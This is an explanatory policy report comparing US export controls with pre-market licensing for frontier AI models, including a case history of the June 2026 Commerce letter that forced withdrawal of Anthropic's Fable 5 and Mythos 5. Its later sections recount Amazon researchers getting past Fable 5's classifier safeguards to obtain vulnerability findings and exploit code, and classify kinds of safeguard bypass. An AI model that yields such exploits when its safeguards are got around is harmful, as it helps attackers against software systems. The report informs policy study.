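# Export controls versus pre-market licensing for governing frontier AI models

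## What does each tool control, and at what point in a model's life?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The abilities that make it useful to a programmer or a biologist can also help an attacker. A government that judges such a model dangerous has two strong legal tools for restricting it. An export control forbids the developer to send the model abroad to certain places or recipients, or for certain uses, without a government license. Pre-market licensing forbids the developer to release the model to anyone until a regulator has reviewed evidence and approved it, much as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with new drugs.

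The main American export statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Its statement of policy, available on GovInfo, allows controls only after officials have considered the effect on the US economy, and only as far as necessary either to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential or to further US foreign policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, applies the statute through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

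Pre-market licensing, which scholars also call approval regulation, aims instead to protect the public from a product. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for AI, defines it as a scheme in which a firm may not market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The FDA runs such a scheme for medicines, and the Federal Aviation Administration runs one for new types of aircraft.

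An export rule controls who may receive a model and where, while a pre-market license determines whether anyone may have it. Both systems use the word "license," but with different meanings. A glossary from UA Little Rock, a public university in Arkansas, defines an export license as the document with which an agency authorizes an applicant to proceed with a stated export, reexport or other regulated activity. A pre-market license authorizes the product itself rather than a particular transfer.

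### Five steps in the life of a model

A model begins with a training run, in which the developer passes enormous amounts of data through a network and adjusts the network's numbers until it performs well. The final numbers, called the model's weights, are stored in what amounts to a single computer file, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer.

A licensing law can start here, before the model file exists. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, a developer planning a training run above a large computation threshold would first need a Training Authorization. To get it, the developer would describe the model, give a timeline, estimate how the model's abilities will grow during training, and show that agreed security measures are in place. During the run, the regulator would write down the requirements for legal release, and the developer would plan experiments to meet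 each one. The scheme starts this early because a spy can steal a finished model before the developer has sold any access to it. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would also require companies to get government authorization to develop certain advanced models, as well as to distribute them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

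Export control barely affects a training run inside the United States if the people working on it are Americans. It mainly affects training abroad, by restricting hardware. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), export law applied to AI before June 2026 almost entirely through rules on the sale of advanced chips.

After training, the developer's own staff use the model for research or to write code. Export law can reach this internal use through the "deemed export" rule. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. According to the Bureau's *Deemed Exports*, the rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or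 "protected individuals" such as refugees. If the government has put a model's weights under control, someone who gives the file to an Indian colleague working in San Francisco on a work visa has probably exported it to India. Rozenshtein points out that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix a dangerous model.

A pre-market license that governs only sales does not cover a company's internal use of its model. This is a gap if the concern is theft or what the company itself does with the model. A law can count internal use as deployment, but such a law is hard to enforce. *Certified Safe* puts unsanctioned deployment, including deployment inside the firm, first among the challenges to its own scheme.

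Pre-market licensing exists to control release to customers. Nobody may buy access to a model until the regulator approves it, and approval can carry conditions. In the same proposal, the regulator issues a "model deployment card" with the terms of legal use and safety and security duties that continue after release. Export controls do not cover a sale between two Americans in the United States. Under Bureau of Industry and Security rules, a transfer of technology or software from one person in the country to another who is not a foreign person is not an export.

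Most customers never receive a model's weights. The developer keeps them on its servers, and customers send prompts and receive answers over the internet. This remote access lets customers abroad use a model without possessing it. For a customer in Nairobi, what crosses the border is "access to capability rather than possession of technology" (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). Whether that counts as an export is legally contested. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce had consistently held that remote use of cloud software was not an export, then took the opposite position on two AI models in June 2026. Use and possession are also hard to separate fully, because a foreign competitor can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on the answers,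 a practice called distillation. Pre-market licensing avoids the question of what counts as an export, because a developer without a license can't offer the model to any customer, in Nairobi or elsewhere, unless the statute exempts sales abroad.

The fifth step is the copying of the weights, by sale, theft or publication. A rival that obtains them is in the same position as if it had trained the model, but without having spent hundreds of millions of dollars. Export law has more terms for this step than for any other. If a developer sends controlled weights from Virginia to an Irish company's data center in Ireland, that is an export. If the Irish company sends them on to Singapore, that is a reexport. If it gives them to another firm in Ireland, that is an in-country transfer, which the regulations define as a change of end use or end user within one foreign country. All three moves fall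 under American jurisdiction because the EAR cover items of US origin wherever they are. But a license is required only when a further rule, or an order from BIS, imposes that requirement on the item.

This system misses two kinds of copying. Thieves take weights without applying for a license, and the EAR exclude published software, which matters for open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. According to Reddie, export restrictions have so far spared these models for the practical reason that nobody can contain the spread of weights once they are public. A licensing law could forbid publication in advance and could make protection against theft a condition of permission to train. At this step, a licensing law might therefore keep weights out of foreign hands more reliably than an export control does, even if it has no rule about foreigners.

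### The two tools side by side

The United States has an export control system but no licensing statute for AI models, so the right-hand column is based on the FDA's example and on proposals for licensing AI.

| | Export control | Pre-market licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A transfer to a foreign person or place, where a rule or order requires a license | Release of a model above a legal threshold; in broader designs, training it |
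| Decision-maker | BIS, under the Secretary of Commerce | A regulator that Congress empowers |
| Burden of proof | Government must first find a ground for control; the exporter must then seek permission | The developer must show that the model is safe |
| Default if the government is silent | Transfer is legal before a license requirement exists, illegal after | No release, unless the statute sets a deadline for refusal |
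| Effect on domestic users | None on paper; they lose access if the developer cannot separate them from foreigners | No access until approval |
| Effect on foreign developers | They lose access to controlled US models and chips | They need approval to sell in the licensing country |

The rows on proof and silence are related. Under an export control, the government has to act first, but it can act quickly. BIS can send one company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a license for stated exports, and the requirement takes effect at once with no public rulemaking. S&P Global (2026) reported that the June 2026 letter went out without interagency review, and that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the law required none. A company that receives such a letter is in much the same position as a drug maker with a pending application, because neither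 may go ahead until an official approves.

Pre-market licensing makes every covered firm wait for approval before release, though legislators can limit the wait by setting the regulator a deadline. The US drug law of 1938 required makers to submit evidence of safety but gave the FDA only 60 days to deny an unsafe drug. If the agency missed the deadline, the maker could sell the drug. Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962. A licensing law for AI would have to settle whether to set a deadline and how long it should be, and the choice matters a good deal because a model can lose its lead within months.

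Neither tool does much about a foreign company that trains a model on its own hardware and sells it in its own country. In August 2026 the EAR still contained a rule that extended US jurisdiction to certain weights produced abroad with controlled American computing equipment, but BIS was not enforcing the license requirement behind it. The tools differ most when a foreign model enters the US market. Export controls don't stop imports, but a licensing law could hold the foreign developer to the same test as an American one.

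### Duties that stop short of a license

Much of what politicians and journalists call "AI licensing" is something weaker. If a developer may release a model when the government does nothing, the law imposes a duty other than getting a license.

Notification is the lightest of these. The developer tells an agency what it is training, what it is about to release, or what has gone wrong. An audit adds an outsider who checks the developer's conduct against a standard. Testing without a veto goes further because government experts examine the model itself before release, but the developer may ignore their findings. All three give officials information that may lead to pressure or a lawsuit, but none requires the developer to get officials' consent before release.

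California, New York and Illinois have legislated at this level. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes their laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 created a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) quotes the order's disclaimer that nothing in the relevant section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

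A draft federal bill that the AI company Anthropic has shared with members of Congress comes closer to licensing. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the largest developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and accept regular review by registered outside evaluators, who would report any imminent listed risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that a disaster is both foreseeable and a near-term risk. The disaster would have to cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, and result from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The government would carry the burden of proof, and the model could stay on sale until the judge ruled, which is the reverse of how a license works.

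### Why compare them at all

Either tool can take a model off the market, although on paper the two barely overlap. In 2026 the United States used an export control to do what product approval does in other areas of US law. On June 12 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a license before any foreign person could use its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for every customer, including Americans.

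The directive differed from licensing because it named two models from one company and left every other developer free to release without asking. Several commentators nonetheless concluded that it amounted to licensing. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* called it the mandatory preclearance that the executive order had disclaimed only days before. The Cato Institute, which opposes FDA-style approval for AI, saw "a licensing system in disguise." It thought the directive was in some ways worse than open licensing because regulators acting under a statute would at least have to publish reasons and hear appeals, which is a fair complaint about procedure.

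Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* gives a simpler explanation for the choice of tool, which is that Commerce may have only one-off private directives to use unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules for AI. Anthropic objected to the order but repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "statutory process". According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), members of both parties supported bills in mid-November that would impose mandatory safety frameworks on frontier developers. The firm considered the scope and timing of any law uncertain because different parties would soon control Congress and the White House.

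## Can existing export law reach an AI model?

Until Congress passes a law on frontier models, the government must rely on the existing export statute. That statute plainly covers model weights that a developer keeps private. Lawyers dispute whether it also covers a foreigner querying a model on an American server, and BIS has given different answers over time.

### How an item comes under control

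The EAR apply to "items," which covers physical goods, software and technology. An item is "subject to the EAR" if it is in the United States, or if it is of US origin, wherever it is. Some foreign-made items are also subject to the EAR, either because they contain enough controlled US parts or because they were made with controlled US technology or equipment. Lawyers call the second ground the foreign direct product rule. Services are not items, and much of the argument about AI depends on that distinction.

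License requirements usually come from BIS's Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips are 3A090, and computers that contain them are 4A090. The first digit gives the field (3 for electronics, 4 for computers) and the letter gives the kind of item (A for equipment, D for software, E for technology). Each entry also states a reason for control, which the exporter checks against the destination to see whether a license is necessary. A license exception may lift the requirement under certain conditions. If no exception is available, the exporter applies for a license, and officials review the application with a "presumption of approval" or a "presumption of denial," as the regulations specify.

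An item not listed on the Commerce Control List can usually be exported without a license. The main limits depend on who will receive it and how they will use it. Part 744 of the EAR requires licenses for certain dangerous uses and users, such as weapons of mass destruction programs and foreign military intelligence services.

Is-informed letters, the private notices that impose a license requirement on one company, come from the same part of the regulations. Several provisions authorize them when there is an unacceptable risk that a stated item will reach a forbidden use or user. BIS can also impose the requirement by amending the regulations. Either way, the requirement can apply only to an item that is already subject to the EAR, so BIS can't use a letter to turn something else into an item.

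The EAR's exclusion for published material covers only what is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. Open weights meet that test if users may share them freely. Weights that only approved researchers may download, or that recipients may not share, probably do not.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

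The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has put model weights on the control list once. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out a week before President Biden left office. It created ECCN 4E091, which covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations.

The bureau used training computation as a proxy for a model's ability because researchers had found that a given design performs better with more computation, and because developers fix their computing budget before training begins. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would have achieved little.

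The entry gives a method for counting training operations. For a network layer with N parameters (adjustable numbers), each piece of training data takes 2N operations to run forward through the layer and another 4N to work backward and adjust the parameters. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes 6ND operations. By this formula, a model with one trillion parameters crosses the threshold of 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion word fragments (6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.02 × 10^26).

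The total included fine-tuning but not data collection. If more than 10 percent of the training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer also had to add the operations spent on generating that data. If that model's weights were unpublished too, the developer had to add the operations spent on training it. A fairly small model trained on a frontier model's answers could therefore be subject to control.

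The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted models built on published weights, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the training operations, whichever was higher. (The rule's preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25.) Closed models were exempt if they were weaker than the best open-weight model, because there would be little reason to steal them when a better model was free. The threshold for this last exemption would have risen as open-weight models improved, and if any company in the world had published weights that matched the best closed models, 4E091 would have covered almost nothing.

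The Bureau of Industry and Security gave policy reasons for leaving open weights uncontrolled, in addition to the legal exclusion. It knew of no open-weight model above the threshold and judged the best open-weight models weaker than their closed rivals. It also thought that, for the time being, the benefits to small research groups and companies outweighed the risks. The bureau could change its mind, and it already treats encryption software more strictly than other software. The control list treats encryption software like a physical good because of what it does rather than the information in it.

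Weights above the threshold needed a license for every destination, with an exception for companies based in 18 favored foreign destinations, among them Canada, Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. These companies could receive weights under the exception if they stored them in a facility that met set security standards. The facility could be in any country except Macau and those in BIS's Country Group D:5, which are under US arms embargoes and include China and Russia. License applications carried a presumption of approval for favored destinations and a presumption of denial for all others.

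The rule was lenient on two points that became controversial in June 2026. It waived the deemed-export requirement for employees of companies based in the United States or a favored destination, so a foreign engineer at a San Francisco lab could have handled the weights without a license under this entry. It also put no new limits on apps or application programming interfaces (APIs), through which a customer's software sends prompts to a model. The bureau wanted to control where the weights were stored while letting customers around the world keep using the models.

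The weights entry also gave BIS some control over cloud companies. In the rule, BIS warned them that if they trained a model above the threshold for a customer whose parent company was outside the favored destinations, they might be helping someone export the weights illegally. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concludes that this effectively restricted Chinese AI developers from renting computing power. Lawyers had read the earlier chip rules as not covering such rentals.

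Industry objected to the rule at once, mainly to its limits on chips. A vice president of the chip designer Nvidia told reporters that the rule would do nothing for US security, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained at a Senate hearing that it had signaled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on American AI. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but the Commerce Department announced before they had to that it was rescinding the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation and burdened companies, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

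That announcement did not repeal the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials to ignore it until the bureau formally revoked it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in the middle of the following year, according to Miller & Chevalier (2026). An interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 formally repealed it. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the interim rule removed 4E091, the related foreign direct product rule and the license exception for favored countries.

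The control list currently has no entry for AI model weights. A developer that wants to send them abroad needs a license only if another entry covers them, if the recipient or use is restricted, or if BIS has sent the developer a letter requiring one.

### Is remote use an export?

Commerce's older position on cloud software comes from three BIS advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 and cited in Mayer Brown's article on Mondaq. The position applies only if the customer does not receive technology or source code. Companies have widely relied on the opinions, which are still on the BIS website.

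The reasoning depends on the difference between an item and a service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that a provider of computing power "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The same argument fits an AI model well because the weights stay on the developer's server.

The June 2026 letter to Anthropic treats API access as a "release" of controlled technology, an interpretation that the law firm Mayer Brown calls novel. The firm finds support for the older view, that BIS lacks the power to regulate remote access, in the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would amend ECRA to grant that power. The firm reasons that BIS would not need the bill if it already had the power.

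A pending bill is modest evidence of a gap in the law, since legislators sometimes write one just to settle a doubt. It is stronger evidence that BIS itself had pressed for the bill, as WilmerHale reports, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the statute. The bill has had some bipartisan support but has not become law, and it will lapse when the outgoing Congress ends in January 2027.

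Export law applies to remote use more clearly, but much more narrowly, through the model's answers. Just Security points out that information counts as controlled technology because of its content, whether an engineer or a model wrote it. If a model gives a user abroad controlled details of how to make a radar component, that answer can be an export. The answer does not count as published merely because anyone can open an account, since the model composes it for one person.

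The Law Reform Institute tested this possibility on models from four leading American developers, asking plain questions without trying to get around safeguards. Each model produced information in at least one category that would probably fall under the separate regulations on arms exports. The testers could not confirm that the information was accurate because they did not build anything from it. Just Security argues that the developer would be the exporter in such a case, and could still be liable if a user tricked the model, because civil penalties do not depend on fault.

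This theory applies to each answer separately. Whether an answer needs a license depends on its technical content and on the recipient's nationality and location, which the developer often can't verify. The theory is a poor basis for barring all foreigners from a model, because most answers contain nothing the government controls.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

BIS has dealt with remote access to chips more carefully than with remote access to models. According to Greenberg Traurig, BIS confirmed in May 2026 that companies headquartered in China need a license to obtain advanced American chips even at sites outside China. But those companies could still rent time on the same chips in third countries, including some in Southeast Asia, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. BIS had tried a mild remedy in January 2026, when a rule in the Federal Register made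 certain chip export licenses conditional on the buyer screening its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access.

The November rule, which also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, goes much further. Under a new section 744.24 of the EAR, an exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the center provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule also counts companies whose ultimate parent is based there.

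The limit is 12,000,000 in "aggregate total processing performance," the sum of BIS's performance scores for the chips. The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. BIS counts linked data centers together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's computing over several buildings. If a data center's operator cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. Computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt if the exporter reports it.

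The rule avoids the limits set by the old advisory opinions because its license requirement still attaches to a physical chip, which is undoubtedly an item, and regulates what the owner does with it. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the requirement can arise after the chip has gone abroad. For example, a data center in Malaysia that has served local banks might want to rent most of its capacity to a Chinese company. BIS treats this change of use as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs authorization even though the chips stay where they are.

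WilmerHale doubts that ECRA supports all of this. The firm thinks BIS is in effect regulating a service that foreign companies provide to other foreign companies. It also notes that data centers already serving Chinese companies on a "significant" scale have 90 days to get a license, although BIS has not identified the prohibition the license would lift. BIS said in its announcement that the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which the firm takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

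Most of the rule concerns hardware. A separate part requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that file reports. But the data center control can also affect access to models. Holland & Knight quotes a passage in the preamble that extends it to a data center whose customer provides AI models to a company based in a D:5 country. An American developer that served Chinese corporate clients from rented servers in Singapore could therefore create a licensing problem for the servers' owner, even if nobody could show that using the model was an export.

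### The two powers claimed in June 2026

The letter to Anthropic relied on neither the chip rules nor 4E091, the entry for model weights, which was still in the regulations at the time. That entry would have been a poor fit because BIS had written it to exclude API customers and the developer's own foreign staff. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department claimed two other powers.

Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA authorizes interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Congress wrote the section for technologies too new to be on the control list and set up an interagency process to identify them. It suits frontier models in some ways, because they are new and the section has no fixed list of target countries.

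The difficulty is the definition of "technology," which in the statute means information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, such as a blueprint for a turbine blade. The EAR use "required" instead of "necessary." Mayer Brown points out that the letter does not identify any item for which Anthropic's models are necessary. The firm adds that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models," but it has done so since at least 1996.

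Commerce could make a decent case that existing export law covers model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2025 that a model without trained weights produces meaningless output, so the weights are arguably information that someone needs to use the model's software. That argument supports a control on sending the weights abroad, but it is much weaker support for a control on remote use, because the remote user never receives them.

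The other power is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, one of the provisions that authorize is-informed letters. It lets BIS require a license for any item subject to the EAR when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia. For instance, BIS could use it to stop a company from selling a signal analyzer to a distributor that supplies Russian military intelligence. Mayer Brown accepts that BIS had a factual basis for worrying about such services, given the reported hacking abilities of Anthropic's models. But the letter required a license for every foreign person in every country, whatever the use, and the firm knows of no precedent for that.

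The government might reply that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from anywhere, so the risk of diversion is worldwide. That is a reasonable point about risk, but accepting it would turn a provision about particular intelligence services into a general power over foreign trade. The argument also does not solve the earlier problem, because section 744.22(b) applies only to exports and transfers of items. The courts may have to decide, since an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the letter.

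BIS could also have acted publicly through ECCN 0Y521, the control list's holding category for items that have no permanent entry yet. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control there once it has worked out which technical features make a model dangerous. Every developer could then check its own models against the same description. With a letter, only the recipient learns which of its products are controlled, and other developers have to guess about theirs. But BIS would have to write the description, which is much harder than naming two models. A published entry also would not settle the dispute over remote access, because listing an item does not change what counts as exporting it.

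### A worked example

Suppose a Canadian engineer with no other citizenship and no US permanent residency wants to work with an American frontier model. The table shows how the law treats her in four situations, assuming that no other entry on the control list describes the model and that nobody suspects her of acting for a forbidden user.

| What she does | December 2026, with no letter | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Letter like the one of June 2026 | How clear is the law? |
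|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receives closed weights in Toronto | Export, no license needed | License needed, with an exception for a Canadian company that has secure storage | License needed | Clear that it is an export |
| Uses the model remotely from Toronto | No export, under the BIS opinions | No new restriction | License needed | Disputed |
| Works on the closed weights in San Francisco | Probably a deemed export, no license needed | Exempt if her employer is based in the US or a favored destination | License needed | Fairly clear |
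| Downloads an open-weight model | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR | Clear |

When she receives the weights in Toronto, a file of US origin has crossed the border, which is an export under any reading of the law. Canada's friendly relations with the United States affect only whether she needs a license. BIS could require one at any time by adding a new list entry, and probably by sending a letter if it had adequate grounds.

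Remote use from Toronto is the most contested case, because the BIS opinions and the June letter lead to opposite results. The November rule does not affect the Toronto user, since she doesn't work for a company based in Macau or a D:5 country. An individual answer from the model could still be an export if it contained controlled technology. Even then, she might not need a license, because many controlled items can go to a Canadian in Canada without one.

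In San Francisco, the answer depends on what she handles, because the deemed-export rule covers technology and source code. A 2025 BIS entry classed weights as technology, but BIS has since repealed it, and a lawyer could argue that weights are closer to finished software. If she only prompts her employer's internal model and never sees the weights, her case raises the same dispute as remote use from Toronto. Just Security warns that internal models may lack the public version's safeguards, so her prompts are more likely to bring up controlled information. It recommends that AI companies adopt the technology control plans that defense contractors and universities already use, including logs of each person's use and staff screening.

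The open-weight model is the easiest case, because the exclusion for published material applies wherever she is. But the exclusion covers only what the developer has published. If an American company retrains the model and keeps the new weights private, sending her those weights is an export.

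## What happened when the United States put two models under export control?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, and withdrew both that Friday. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked each exchange and sent requests that looked like hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8, instead. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a program in which selected organizations use the model to find and fix weaknesses in software.

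Anthropic had already described these models' abilities as dangerous. In April it gave an earlier version of Mythos to only 12 launch partners, because the model could find unknown software flaws and combine them into working attacks. By early June about 200 firms had access, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

That growth alarmed officials. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), citing a Washington Post report, says the administration had approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The White House says it first threatened export controls about two weeks before the June letter, over a foreign company's access, according to Axios' *They screwed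 us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that Anthropic had cut off the customer, a global telecom firm, without any such threat.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

The immediate trigger came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 got around its safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic, and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of every frontier model, including those of other companies. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How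 Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of June 12 differ. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that the caller did not explain. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

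The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to obtain an "individually-validated license" before sending either model to any destination in the world, or to any foreign person anywhere. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which quotes the text, also reports that the requirement would last until further notice and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulations' definition of a foreign person also includes organizations not incorporated in the United States.

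Lutnick justified the controls by citing the risk that the models would be diverted to foreign military intelligence, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), but he gave no technical finding to support this. Harvard Law Review notes that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Anthropic said the same day that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

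Americans lost access too because Anthropic had no quick way to identify them. It already blocked access from inside China, but that block relied on users' location, while the letter's rule for people in the United States depended on citizenship or residency status. The order took effect immediately, leaving no time to build identity checks, and a mistake could bring criminal penalties. Anthropic also shut off Mythos 5, although it knew which organizations had access, presumably because they employ foreigners too.

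Officials had asked for something close to this result before they sent the letter. Both sides agree that the government wanted Fable withdrawn, though the government says it also offered Anthropic the option of fixing the fault. Anthropic did not withdraw the model voluntarily, and the export control then led Anthropic to withdraw it.

### The government's case

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and the administration's former AI "czar," gave the government's account in a post on X the day after the order. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. Officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports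 Sacks's argument that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is hard to define as anything but serious. Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency, saying it had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon and then put keeping a consumer product on sale ahead of safety.

Other officials made a larger technical claim, telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround in Fable that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) also quotes a senior official who blamed the controls on how Anthropic responded. Several of the outlet's sources said the government had told Anthropic in advance that this release would be the first test of the new executive order on AI. A White House official told Politico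 that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us," according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The White House also acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to an unnamed source in Albergotti (2026), *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Such a group might have used the model for attacks or copied its abilities by distillation. This worry fits the legal ground in the letter, which was about foreign intelligence services, better than Amazon's finding does. The worry also predates that finding. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable went on sale, according to the Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

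Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he said the job belonged to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, S&P Global reported.

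### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic disputes both the conduct its critics describe and the danger. A source close to the company told Axios that it had notified the government several times of the planned June 9 release and that nobody objected. Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release after helping to test it. Anthropic's side also denies that the company refused to fix anything. Sources close to it told Fox Business that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that in the first call the White House demanded that they take Fable down but gave no details of the fault. On China, a spokesperson told Albergotti that the White House had not raised access to Mythos in its conversations about the Fable bypass.

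Anthropic argued on technical grounds that the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. In its own tests, many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable. Anthropic also lists eight models that it asked for the exploit demonstration, and all eight produced it, including Haiku 4.5, one of its older models.

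Anthropic also explained why it expected small failures. It had set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a buffer around the dangerous ones. A minor bypass gets a response only to requests in this buffer or in a borderline area just past it. A narrow harmful bypass unlocks one dangerous behavior, and a universal bypass unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed every reported bypass of Fable as minor and said that nobody had found a universal one. It doubted that any developer could make a model immune to bypasses, so it argued that recalling a product over a narrow one would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to every developer.

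Outsiders who commented on Amazon's report mostly supported Anthropic's reading of it. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Anthropic had given her the report, which makes her a less independent judge, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also says that the abilities it described were by all accounts not cutting-edge.

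Anthropic is probably right about what Amazon found. But its comparison with weaker models doesn't address the government's broader worry about what capabilities the next bypass might expose. The model behind Fable's safeguards was Mythos, which by Anthropic's own account could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model. Anthropic had also said on June 12 that universal bypasses would probably appear eventually. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. This was at least a reason to treat Anthropic differently, although the government published no evidence that Amazon's technique brought a more serious bypass closer.

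### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday, June 16. The talks improved once a cofounder, Tom Brown, met Lutnick and other senior officials while Amodei stayed away, according to the people who spoke to Wingrove and Metz.

On June 26 Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 without a license to the organizations listed in an annex. The list included more than 100 organizations, all American, among them major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so none of them had to sort staff by nationality. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time," as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*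 (2026) reports.

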